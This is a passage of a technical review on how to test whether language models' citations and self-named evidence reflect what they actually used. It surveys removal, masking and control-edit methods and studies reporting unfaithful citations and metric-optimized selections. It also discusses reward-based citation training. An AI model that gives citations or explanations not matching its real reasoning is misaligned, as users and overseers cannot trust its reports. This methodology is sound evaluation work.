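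To test the model without passage A, the tester must block attention to A from every later token in every layer, including the tokens of the other passages and the question. If the tester blocks attention only while the model writes its answer, the model may already have carried information from A into its internal representation of passage C, and the answer can draw on that.

Once the block is complete, nothing in A can affect the answer. The result is the same as deleting A, except that the remaining text keeps its original position numbers, leaving a gap where A was. This is useful if the tester worries that moving the other passages will change the answer, but the gap may itself be unfamiliar to the model. The first few tokens of the input should stay visible, because many decoder models direct much of their attention there regardless of the content.

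The table from Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh gives no reason to prefer blocking attention to deletion. For two of the three ways of choosing tokens, the instruction-tuned model flagged more sentences when attention was blocked than when the words were deleted. But their test hid scattered words, and hiding a word also makes the next words harder to predict, so some sentences may have been flagged only because they had lost context. Hiding a whole passage leaves only one gap and may cause less trouble, but deleting the passage is simpler and also works with closed models.

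### Training a model or a judge on partial inputs

Training can make partial inputs familiar, but the tester then has to ask whether the trained model is still the one of interest.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) train a separate judge, EVAL-X, to predict each training example's label from a random subset of its features, such as pixels. They keep each feature with a probability of one half and hide the rest. Because the subset is random, EVAL-X can't learn a code in which a selector's choice of features signals the label. L2X, an existing system, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel because its selector identified the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. A model retrained on those selections, as in ROAR, could learn the same code.

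EVAL-X has trouble with very short selections. An image in that collection has 784 pixels, so keeping each one with probability one half almost always leaves between 340 and 445. Inputs with only one pixel will almost never appear in the judge's training, so they are as unfamiliar to it as to any other model. The problem is much smaller with passages. Five passages have 32 equally likely subsets, so A and B alone would make up about 3% of the judge's training examples.

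A good score from EVAL-X shows that the selected evidence predicts the correct label, but not that the original model used that evidence. Training the judge to predict the original model's answers instead would come closer to testing this, but two models can give the same answers for different reasons.

F-Fidelity (Zheng et al., 2025) fine-tunes a copy of the tested model on edited inputs and scores that copy. Basu and Chakraborty point out that this requires access to the weights and new training for each dataset. The copy may also rely on different evidence than the original model does, as with Hase and colleagues' counterfactual training. Comparing the two models' answers on unedited inputs can reveal a large change but can't rule out a subtle one.

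The best solution is to use a model trained from the start on text with parts missing. Andreas Madsen and others developed this idea for masked language models similar to BERT, and called such models *faithfulness measurable*. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a larger model trained to generate text by reconstructing masked tokens. They argue that the mask token therefore has a learned meaning, "no information at this position", and that replacing text with it produces familiar inputs by construction. The model scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

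The claim is stronger for scattered words than for passages. The standard form of this training masks each token independently with the same probability. Even when that probability is 90%, a particular run of 100 tokens is completely masked only about once in 38,000 examples, and most of the surrounding text is then masked too. A fully masked passage among intact ones would therefore still be unusual. Sometimes masking whole passages during training would address this, but only developers can do that.

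### Soft perturbation

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* uses importance scores from an explanation method to decide how much of each token to remove. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and *soft perturbation* sets some of them to zero at random. If a token has an importance of 0.9 and a vector of 768 numbers, the sufficiency test keeps about 691 of them and the comprehensiveness test keeps about 77.

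Let X′ be the softly edited input and d(X′) the fall in the probability of the original answer, counting any rise as zero. Let d(0) be the fall when every vector is zero. The two scores are:

Soft-NS = 1 − d(X′) / d(0)

Soft-NC = d(X′) / d(0)

These are soft versions of recovery and removal impact, and higher is better for both. On BERT-type classifiers, they ranked real explanations above random ones more often than the ordinary scores did. The rate rose from 39.4% to 52.9% for comprehensiveness and from 34.9% to 46.2% for sufficiency. Chance is 50%, so even the best rate is only slightly above it, though ties may have lowered some of the figures.

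*ReAGent* (2024) applied the scores to models that generate text. *Noiser* (2025) notes that such models have no class probability to compare, so later versions of the scores measure how much the whole next-token distribution changes.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that the comparison is flawed because the importance scores determine how much text remains. A method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the input and therefore looks more sufficient. Their version keeps or blanks each token's whole vector, which lets them count the words kept. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews.

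| Explanation method | Expected number of words kept | Original Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second only because they kept the most words. The correction raises every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen separately for each method and input so that the average equals a fixed target π:

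(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words. Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.01. The second set is the square of the first, so the methods rank the words identically, but they would keep 2 and 1.32 words on average. With π = 0.33, the correction squares the first set and leaves the second unchanged, so the two methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarize the results by the area under the curve.

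After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested, but they still beat several real methods on comprehensiveness. Some comprehensiveness scores on BoolQ were well above 1, including 1.888 for random scores on one model. A score above 1 means that partly blanked text moved the model's output further than completely blank text did, so these inputs were probably still disruptive. Huang and Chan acknowledge that their edited inputs may differ from natural text.

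Soft perturbation adds little to a test of cited passages, because it becomes ordinary removal with zero vectors when every selected token has a score of 1 and every other token a score of 0. But the correction confirms that comparisons between systems need to hold selection length fixed.

### Subtracting the effect of a control edit

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, observes that tests of faithfulness rarely measure a model's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt as a separate variable. A control edit provides that measurement. The procedure for a removal test is:

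1. Record the number of selected passages, their length and their positions.
2. Choose unselected passages that match them as closely as possible. Exclude any that repeat the selected evidence.
3. Remove the control passages from the original input, with the same repairs to labels and layout.
4. Measure the probability of the same original answer.
5. Repeat with other control passages where possible, and average the results.
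6. Subtract the control drop from the removal drop for each question, then average over the questions.

In the Halden example, removing passages A and B lowers the probability of "Lund" from 0.90 to 0.15, a drop of 0.75. Suppose that removing D and E lowers it to 0.86. Editing then accounts for 0.04 of the drop, and 0.71 remains:

corrected comprehensiveness = (0.90 − 0.15) − (0.90 − 0.86) = 0.71

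The probability on the full input cancels out, so the corrected score is 0.86 − 0.15. When the tester compares generated answers, the subtraction also removes the run-to-run variation, which affects both edits. On the logarithmic scale, the correction changes the removal drop from 1.79 to ln(0.86/0.15) = 1.75.

Positions can't match exactly, because A and B come first in the list and D and E come last. Shuffling the passages for each question, then keeping that order in every run of the question, prevents the selected evidence from always occupying the most influential positions.

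Basu and Chakraborty turn their comparison with random selections into a significance test. For M random selections, they calculate

p = (1 + number of random selections that score at least as well) / (M + 1)

With 50 random selections, p can be as low as 0.02. The Halden example has only three pairs of passages that avoid A and B, so p cannot fall below 0.25. A tester with only a few passages therefore needs to combine results from many questions before claiming a significant effect.

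A sufficiency test needs a different control because keeping only A and B means removing C, D and E, and any other set of three passages would include some of the evidence. The tester can keep A and B and replace the other three with irrelevant passages of the same length. The difference between this run and the one with A and B alone estimates the effect of shortening the input.

### When the control does not match

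The subtraction assumes that both edits are equally unfamiliar and that the control passages contribute nothing to the answer. The second assumption is easier to check. If D supports the answer, removing it also removes evidence, so the correction is too large. If D contains a misleading birthplace, removing it may raise the probability of "Lund" to 0.94, which makes the corrected score 0.79, higher than the original 0.75. The extra 0.04 comes from removing the misleading birthplace, so the tester should use other control passages.

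Two edits that delete the same number of words can make an input unfamiliar to different degrees. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results for deletion, the instruction-tuned model flagged 19.9% of inputs when gradients chose the tokens but 81.4% when KernelSHAP did, although both deleted the same share of the text. Evidence often includes names and nouns that the rest of a sentence depends on, so deleting it can damage the grammar more than deleting other words. Deleting whole passages reduces this problem, but the deleted evidence may have introduced a person whom later passages mention only by surname.

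Another difficulty is that the control runs leave the evidence in place. A model that has read A and B may be so confident that shortening the input hardly affects it, but the same change might matter much more without them. To check, the tester can remove D and E from the input that already lacks A and B. If the probability of "Lund" goes from 0.15 to 0.13, shortening the input still has little effect. If it falls to 0.06, the control edit has probably underestimated the disruption, or D and E contained clues after all.

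Removing the evidence also makes the question unanswerable, which no control edit does. A model may respond to that situation in a way that has little to do with the missing fact, for example by producing a long apology in the wrong format. Three measurements help to detect such differences:

- *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model. The tester calculates it for each remaining passage before and after the edit and compares the increases. A larger increase after the evidence is removed suggests a less familiar input, although it may also reflect context that the missing passages supplied. If the tested model doesn't return these probabilities, an open model can give a rough estimate.
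- *Refusals* are a reasonable response to missing evidence. After a control edit, they are a sign of disruption.
- *Malformed answers* include empty or repetitive text, a broken format and citations of passages that are not in the input.

The following results are invented, for 200 questions.

| | Unedited | Evidence removed | Control edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above the 99th percentile of unedited inputs | 1% | 3% | 2% |
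| Refusals | 2% | 41% | 3% |
| Malformed answers | 1% | 9% | 1% |

The perplexities suggest that the two edits are about equally unfamiliar as text, and the refusals are what a careful model should produce. The malformed answers are the problem, because they are much more common when the evidence is missing. The tester should read them, correct the prompt if they have a common cause, and rerun every condition. If malformed answers persist, the tester should report the corrected score both with and without the affected questions. A question that is left out should be removed from every condition, not just the one in which it failed.

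When the measurements disagree or the control is doubtful, a second kind of edit is worth running. Removal and replacement have different weaknesses, so the tester can run both, each with its own control. Basu and Chakraborty checked this approach on four cases in which an explanation had picked words such as "a" over words such as "gorgeous", and the explanation correctly scored below every random selection under both kinds of edit. Four cases is a small sample, and both edits can share a fault. If the corrected scores differ widely, the tester should report both instead of averaging them, because the gap shows how much the result depends on the edit.

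## What the tests have found about evidence chosen by large models

The edits and controls described so far work for any selection, including one computed by an outside method. Testing matters particularly when a model names its own evidence. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that a model writes such an explanation by the same process as the rest of its output, without access to information about how it reached its answer. Researchers first tested models' lists of important words and later their citations. The models in the older studies are now several generations out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the weaknesses in the design of those studies are still common.

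### Words that models call important

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to classify 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to give every word an importance score between −1 and 1. They then computed the ERASER scores by removing the highest-scoring words or keeping only those. Because they had no access to probabilities, they used the confidence ChatGPT stated, from 0 to 1.

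When ChatGPT gave its judgement before scoring the words, its word scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.27 and a sufficiency of 0.22. LIME, which needed an average of 183 altered copies of each sentence, had 0.27 and 0.20. Huang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's own word scores could replace LIME and take less computation. But they don't report results for randomly chosen words, so these figures don't show whether either method did well.

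ChatGPT's stated confidence was also too coarse to measure the effect of removing words. In one example, its confidence was 0.90 for the sentence "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever." The confidence was still 0.80 when only "One of the, movies." was left, and fell to 0.50 only when "One" was also removed. Deleting a single word left the confidence unchanged for 54.5% of words, or 82.6% when ChatGPT had to write the word scores before its judgement. The explanations disagreed strongly about which words mattered but scored about equally well. Huang and colleagues suspect that their measures did not separate good explanations from bad ones.

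Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, avoided confidence numbers by asking for a category. Their test of important words has four steps:

1. The model classifies a text, for example as a positive or negative film review.
2. The model lists the words without which nobody could determine the answer.
3. A program replaces those words with "[REDACTED]".
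4. The model classifies the redacted text in a new session, with "unknown" as one of the permitted answers.

The list passes if the model can no longer classify the text. The test uses a new session because a model that can still see the earlier conversation may give the answer the tester seems to want. In one variant, the model does the redacting itself, and in another it makes a small edit that should produce the opposite answer.

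Madsen and colleagues tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on film reviews, two sets of reading questions and a task of judging whether one text follows from another. The best kind of explanation depended on both the model and the task. On film reviews, edits to the opposite answer worked best for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and the model's own redactions for Falcon 40B. With the largest Llama 2 model, word lists worked on only two of the four datasets, and edits to the opposite answer worked only on film reviews. Madsen and colleagues conclude that such explanations should not be trusted in general.

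The procedure used by Madsen and colleagues has no control redaction. A model that answers "unknown" whenever it sees several redacted words would pass with any list. They acknowledge that a model could also pass by redacting the whole text, though they did not see this happen. They checked that the warning about redacted words hardly changed accuracy, but this doesn't show how the model responds to the redactions. They also discarded every text that the model had classified wrongly. They had a good reason to do this for the third variant, since a model that calls a positive review negative could "reverse" its answer without changing a word. But the results therefore apply only to correct answers and have the bias that Pan and Pan derived.

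In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo to name the words behind their answers, then masked those words and checked whether the prediction flipped. They included examples that the models answered wrongly. The texts came from e-SNLI, FEVER and a small set of medical biographies. To keep the number of masked words equal, they told the models to name as many words as human annotators had marked. For the three open models, they also selected words by attention weights and gradients, and these words were more faithful than the ones the models named.

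Fayyaz and colleagues trace some of the inconclusive results in earlier studies to poor classifiers. Before fine-tuning, the open models were close to random on e-SNLI and FEVER, and some gave almost every example the same label. Such a model's prediction seldom changes, whichever words the tester masks, so good and bad lists of evidence words get similar results. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the open models on 5,000 examples per task, which made them much more accurate and meant that masking words could change their predictions.

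Fine-tuning did not similarly improve the models' choice of words to name as evidence. On e-SNLI, agreement with the human marks fell from 43.1 to 30.0 on a scale of 100 for Llama 3's own list, but rose from 44.6 to 49.2 for a gradient method. Random words scored 26.5. These figures measure plausibility, but they suggest that a model can improve at a task without improving at naming the words that decide it. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that the words three small models named correlated well with human judgement but did not reliably describe how the models had decided.

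### What the 57% figure counts

Wallat and colleagues carried out the best-known test of citations. Their abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment measured something narrower than how often a model's ordinary citations point to documents it did not use.

They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. It received questions from Natural Questions with five Wikipedia passages each. The test then went as follows:

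1. The model answered with citations.
2. A program took a cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor Penguin".
3. The program added this phrase, without any context, to the end of a different document.
4. The model answered again, and Wallat and colleagues counted how often it cited the doctored document.

They chose the document to doctor in three ways:

| Document that received the phrase | Questions prepared | Doctored document cited |
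|---|---|---|
| A random document, added to the input | 1,344 | 12% |
| One that the model had predicted to be relevant but had not cited | 702 | 57% |
| One that the model had cited for other information | 829 | 55% |

The old phrase reappeared in only 63% to 70% of the new answers. The 12% is 116 of 936 cases, and 936 is 70% of 1,344, so the percentages apparently exclude answers without the phrase.

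The 57% is therefore the share of doctored documents that the model cited, in the group where that share was highest. It doesn't measure how many citations in the original answers were unfaithful. The document that the model first cited stayed in the input unchanged, so the test can't show whether the first answer depended on it. Suppose a model answers "Lund" in the Halden example and cites passage B. The tester adds "Lund" to passage D, and the model now cites both B and D. This counts as a hit, although the model may have taken the answer from B both times.

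With a matching phrase added, the model cited random documents in 12% of cases and documents already on the topic in 57%. Wallat and colleagues see both results as signs that the model matches words when it cites. In a relevant document, though, the added phrase may look like real support. For example, a passage about the largest penguins that ends with "Emperor Penguin" nearly answers the question. Adding an unrelated phrase to the same documents would have shown how often the model cites them anyway.

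Even so, the result is good evidence that a few copied words can affect what this model cites. Khan and Bhuyan's planted-word test, which found a rate of about 13%, was stricter because it required the citation to move. Neither experiment removes the cited evidence. Such a test would check one of Wallat and colleagues' two conditions, that altering the relevant information in a cited document should change the answer or how the model reaches it. They tested only the other, that adding irrelevant material should leave the citations alone while the answer stays the same. They call their test preliminary and ask for better control settings.

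### Cited sources compared with traced ones

In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed the cited evidence and compared the effect with that of removing two other selections of the same size. They studied models that accept text, images, audio and video, and treated each passage, image, or roughly one-second segment of a recording as a source unit. Their tracing method, also called OmniTrace, scores a unit by adding up the attention it receives in the last third of the model's layers while the model writes its response.

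To test a selection, they kept the original response and hid the selected units behind placeholders of the same length, such as silence, black frames or blank tokens. They then measured the fall in the average log-probability per token and subtracted the fall from hiding random units:

lift = drop(selected units) − average drop(equally many random units)

The model had to cite a time span or passage after each sentence that used the source. For every response with a valid citation, Yan and colleagues compared the lift of the cited units with that of an equal number of traced units.

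| Model | Audio | Documents with text and images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Traced units had 3.1 times the lift | Traced units had 1.7 times the lift | About level |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Traced units had 1.5 times the lift | Cited units had more lift | Cited units had more lift |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Traced units had 1.2 times the lift | No figure given | No figure given |

The units that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B cited mattered more than random ones on average, with lifts of 0.040 on audio, 0.184 on documents and 0.013 on video. Its citations therefore contained some information about what the model used. But only 38% of its audio responses and 31% of its video responses cited a valid source, compared with 82% for documents. Some citations were plainly not based on the recording, since 32 of the 120 audio responses that gave a time span repeated the example span from the instruction.

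The traced units are a demanding standard, because a model can cite something it relied on without citing whatever had the largest effect. A factor of 3.1 therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the citations were wrong. Yan and colleagues had also chosen their method's settings on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, using the same kind of test on other videos. That may have helped the method on that model, and its advantage on audio was smaller on the other two.

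A similar explanation accounts for part of the reversal for MiniCPM-o 4.5. On documents, the tracing method achieved only 23% of the lift that came from removing each unit in turn and hiding those with the largest effects, so the citations were compared with a weak method. But when Yan and colleagues looked at single sentences, the cited passages also had a higher lift than those found by removing each unit in turn (0.907 compared with 0.736). The two figures come from different sets of responses, since only some responses had citations, so they don't prove that the citations were better. Still, they make it hard to claim that models in general can't name the evidence they used.

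The audio and video questions were multiple-choice, and the models explained their reasoning before giving the letter of their answer. The lift for a whole response weights every token equally, so it shows mainly what the written reasoning depended on, and the letter hardly affects it. A cited second of audio could matter greatly to the description of a sound but not at all to the final choice.

### Comparing citations with the effect of each source

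Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, propose a way to check every document in the input, including those the model did not cite. Their system gives Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ten passages for a HotpotQA question and lets it cite at most two. It then removes one passage at a time and lets the model answer again. The influence of a passage is

influence = 0.8 × (change in the words of the answer) + 0.2 × (change in the set of citations)

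Each change runs from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. A passage counts as influential if it reaches a threshold, which gives four labels:

| | Influential | Not influential |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

This is a useful way to set out the possibilities, but the measure has several faults. It compares words rather than meanings, so changing "Lund" to "Lund Sweden" is enough to produce a score of at least 0.4. Removing a cited passage also changes the citations automatically, which adds at least 0.1 if the model had cited two passages. "Hallucinated citation" is too strong a label, because a passage can also score low when the evidence is redundant.

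The threshold for counting a passage as influential causes a more serious problem. It is the median influence of the passages for that question, or a fixed minimum if the median is lower. When the median is used, about half the passages count as influential whatever the model does. With ten passages and at most two citations, at least three uncited passages will then be labeled "uncited influential", so the number of such passages can't show how common the mismatch is.

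In one example from Faizan and Alharthi, a model was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. One cited source had only weak influence, while seven uncited sources changed the output. If seven or more of ten passages have at least the median influence, several of them must have exactly the same influence. The model may have changed its answer in the same way whichever of these passages was removed, which would look more like a reaction to any change in the input than reliance on seven separate sources. A control edit, such as reordering the passages, could have tested this.

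Faizan and Alharthi ran the system on 7,405 questions but switched off the removals because of the cost, so the mismatch between citation and influence rests on one example. In the full run, citations scored 71.55% against the passages that HotpotQA lists as support, and answer accuracy was 53.53%. Neither number measures influence, though Faizan and Alharthi take the difference as a sign of the same mismatch across the whole dataset. A model can cite the right passages, rely on them and still give a wrong answer.

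They also prove a lower bound on how much the model's probabilities must shift when removing a passage changes its answer. If the model always gives its preferred next token a probability of at least 1 − ε, with ε below one half, then the distributions with and without the passage must differ at the first changed token by at least 2(½ − ε)² in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. With ε = 0.1, this is 0.32. The change is then more than a small shift between two nearly equal tokens, but it could still come from the edit itself and not from the lost evidence. Nothing can be concluded from an unchanged answer, since the probabilities may have shifted without changing the preferred token.

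### How a model decides to cite

All the tests so far examine only the model's inputs and outputs. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the parts that determine whether it adds a citation. They gave it simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contains the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. They told the model to cite the document only for information taken from it.

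They used *activation patching*, which copies the internal values at one point in the model from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. Their output measure was the difference in score between the token that opens a citation and the full stop that ends the sentence without one. For each patch, they calculated

patching score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

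where each term is that difference in the run named. A patching score of 1 means that the patch produced the full tendency to cite, even though the model had read the irrelevant document.

Much of the effect went through the name that the document and the question share. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model passes that information to "Uganda" in the question. Both runs use the same question, but swapping the internal values at that word between runs was enough to restore or suppress the citation. Many parts of the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting one attention head there removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but no single part could produce most of that tendency alone.

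van Dort and Heuss expected the internal values at the answer itself to be among the most decisive, because a faithful citation should depend on how the model produced the answer. They were not, so van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing may run alongside answering and not follow from it. Their interventions give some support to this. When they amplified the parts involved in citing by 20%, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had previously left out, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct. Yet when they did the same on HotpotQA, answers also improved, from 55% to 64% correct, so the two processes can't be entirely separate.

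The experiment also doesn't show how shallow the matching is, because the relevant document had both the right name and the answer, and the irrelevant one had neither. Testing the model on a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would show whether a shared name is enough for a citation. More importantly, a model could decide to cite a document because the names match and still take the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, and they studied one model with a single document in the input. Their findings explain how an unfaithful citation could arise, which makes the planted-phrase results easier to understand, but they don't show how often this happens.

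### Comparing the results

The studies differ greatly in what they compared the named evidence with.

| Study | Edit | Comparison | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Delete or keep the words with high scores | Two other explanation methods | No random words |
| Madsen and colleagues | Redact the listed words | Other kinds of explanation | No control redaction, and correct answers only |
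| Wallat and colleagues | Add a phrase to another document | Three kinds of document | Cited evidence stays in place |
| Yan and colleagues | Hide the cited units | Random and traced units | No run with every unit hidden |
| Faizan and Alharthi | Remove one passage at a time | The other passages | No control edit, and only one example |

None of the three citation tests includes a run without documents, so they can't distinguish evidence the model didn't use from evidence for something it already knew. Jain and Vedam's experiment on Qwen-3 8B included such a run, but they selected passages that were both cited and known to support the correct answer.

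These results can't be combined into an overall rate of unfaithful evidence. The 57% is a share of doctored documents, the factor of 3.1 compares the sizes of two effects, and the threshold in *ProvenAI* largely fixes the share of influential passages in advance. To estimate a rate for ordinary citations, a study would need to sample ordinary answers and, on the same questions, remove the cited evidence and its copies, make a control edit, and run the model without documents.

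In tests that compared cited or quoted evidence with a random control, the cited or quoted evidence usually had more effect. This was true of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiniCPM-o 4.5 on all three kinds of source, and of the enrolment forecasts in *SAE-Audit*. But models often fail to name the evidence with the largest effect, as Llama-3.1-70B did on most of Naphade's questions.

The choice of edit can affect the results more than any of these differences. Yan and colleagues compared two ways of hiding a random text passage. Replacing it with blank tokens lowered the average log-probability per token by 0.03, while replacing every token with the same averaged vector lowered it by 1.70, regardless of which passage they hid. They rejected the second edit for text because the drop reflected damage from the replacement itself. On audio and video, the two kinds of edit gave nearly the same results, so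 an edit that works for one type of source may be useless for another.

Asking for evidence can also change the answer. ChatGPT classified 92% of the film sentences correctly when it gave only a judgement, but between 80% and 88% when it also had to name important words. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on video questions fell from 72.3% to 55.3% when it had to cite time spans, though MiniCPM-o 4.5 lost less than two points. *From Plausible to Actionable* gives this effect as one reason to doubt that a model's own explanations are faithful. Huang and colleagues treat each prompt as creating a different model, and Yan and colleagues tested citations only on the responses that contained them. Both precautions are sensible because a citation obtained by asking the question again with a new instruction may belong to a different answer from the one the user saw.

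Evidence about more recent models, such as the feature rankings in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, is somewhat more favourable, although it comes from different tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had a second model predict what the first would do, with and without the first model's explanation. The explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and with the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more useful explanations, but proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. This result can't replace a removal test, because an explanation can improve predictions by describing a model's general behaviour even if it names the wrong passage as the source of a particular answer.

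## How a selection can score well without being the model's reason

The tests described so far score an existing selection. A developer can also use the scores to choose a selection or to train the model that makes it. A high score then partly reflects the search for a high score, and it may come from quirks in how the model handles edited text.

### Training a model on its own removal tests

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned the two tests into a reward for better citations. They began with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that already cites sentences after each statement it writes. For each statement, they add two terms. The *probability drop* is the removal drop defined earlier, and the *probability hold* is the isolation loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better for both. For a statement r, the documents C and the cited sentences E, the sum is:

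reward = ln p(r | E) − ln p(r | C without E)

For passages A and B in the Halden example, this is ln(0.84/0.15) = 1.72.

The probability with all the documents appears in both terms with opposite signs and cancels out, so the reward compares only the two edited inputs, not the input that produced the response. Suppose conflicting passages had kept the probability of "Lund" at 0.16 with all five passages, while the edited inputs still gave 0.84 and 0.15. Removing A and B would lower the probability only from 0.16 to 0.15, but the reward would still be 1.72. The cancellation doesn't affect the choice between citations for one response, because the cancelled term is the same for every candidate. But it makes the reward an unreliable measure of how much the model relied on the cited passages, so a tester should report the two terms separately.

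Long citations also score higher. Citing all five Halden passages would give ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, well above the score for citing only A and B. Chuang and colleagues therefore excluded citations of more than 384 tokens, unless they consisted of a single sentence.

The simpler way to use the reward leaves the model unchanged. The model writes its response, samples ten candidate citations for each statement, and keeps the one with the highest reward. Many candidates are identical, which leaves about five distinct ones. The table compares ways of choosing among the candidates on HotpotQA. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement (recall) and whether each cited passage was relevant support (precision). The lengths are averages over all five datasets in the benchmark.

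| How the citation was chosen | Recall | Precision | F1 | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's ordinary citation | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Longest of ten | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Highest probability drop | 65.6 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Highest probability hold | 66.2 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 93.4 |
| Highest sum | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |

Choosing from ten candidates for every statement is slow, so Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to write the better citations directly. For 2,000 questions with documents, they paired each original response with a version that had the same statements but higher-reward citations. They then used preference training to make the model favour the second version.

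Those citations were slightly longer on average, so the model could learn to write longer citations rather than better ones. To prevent this, *length balancing* adds random nearby sentences to the original citation when it is the shorter one. Without it, the trained model's citations grew to 152.9 tokens and its F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5, below the untrained model. With it, the length was 105.7 tokens and F1 was 71.5. The problem returned when the training data increased to 8,000 examples, with citations reaching 195.2 tokens and F1 falling to 64.4.

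Average F1 across the benchmark rose from 73.8 to 77.5 with best-of-ten sampling, to 77.9 with preference training and to 79.1 with both. These scores depend on GPT-4o's judgments of support, so they are evidence that the citations are plausible, not that the model relied on them. They still show that a reward based on removal tends to pick out supporting sentences, which is useful to readers. Finding out whether the new citations are also more faithful would require a separate removal test with control edits.

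The comparison with ContextCite has the same limitation. ContextCite reached an F1 of 68.9 with 256 edits per statement, and Chuang and colleagues attribute its lower score to having to estimate every sentence's importance from scratch. But ContextCite tries to find what influenced the model, and LongCite-8B, trained on annotated citations, had already beaten it before any use of the reward. Judging whether the cited sentences support a statement can't establish which method finds the sentences the model used.

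Small differences in the reward are also weak evidence. In one example from Chuang and colleagues, the best citation scored 0.578, while another that left out a needed sentence and included an irrelevant one scored 0.547. By the formula, the ratio of the two probabilities differed by only about 3% between these citations, and an awkward gap in the text could easily produce a difference that small.

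### Searching for the highest score

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why anyone should use a method such as LIME and then check its ERASER scores when a program can search for the word ranking with the best scores. This search is possible because computing the scores requires only the model and the text. Their search maximizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every possible number of removed or kept words.

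Their program uses *beam search*. It tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 most promising choices, tries each remaining word in second place, and continues until every word has a rank. On film-review sentences averaging 19 words, with a RoBERTa classifier, the results were:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
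| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Removing one word at a time | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random order | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. A version that kept only one ranking at each step took 0.38 seconds and still scored better than LIME. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who accepts these scores as the measure of quality has no reason to use another method.

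The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it. Zhou and Shah tested two versions of this objection. The first is that the search merely exploits the formula, in which case its rankings should do badly on related measures. The rankings did well on most of them. For example, removing 25.2% of the words in the search's order was enough to change the prediction, compared with 28.1% for LIME. The second version is that the search exploits rare combinations of words that happen to confuse the model, in which case small changes to the ranking should ruin its score. The search still had the best comprehensiveness after Zhou and Shah added random noise with a standard deviation of four places to every rank.

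These results rule out the crudest overfitting, but every measure involves deleting words from a text and running the same model on what remains. The measures can therefore share the distortion that Hase and colleagues found in their own searches, where random variation in the model's output on unfamiliar inputs probably raised the scores. Zhou and Shah do not study the choice of removal method.

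Choosing the highest-scoring selection also biases the score upward. Suppose ten selections are equally good, but quirks of the edited text move each score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be 0.077 above their shared true value. Searching is a reasonable way to find candidate evidence, but the highest score from the search doesn't test that evidence. The tester should score the chosen selection again with a different edit, for example by replacing passages if the search deleted them. A fair random baseline would also take the best of as many random selections as the search scored.

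### Scoring well by recognizing the edit

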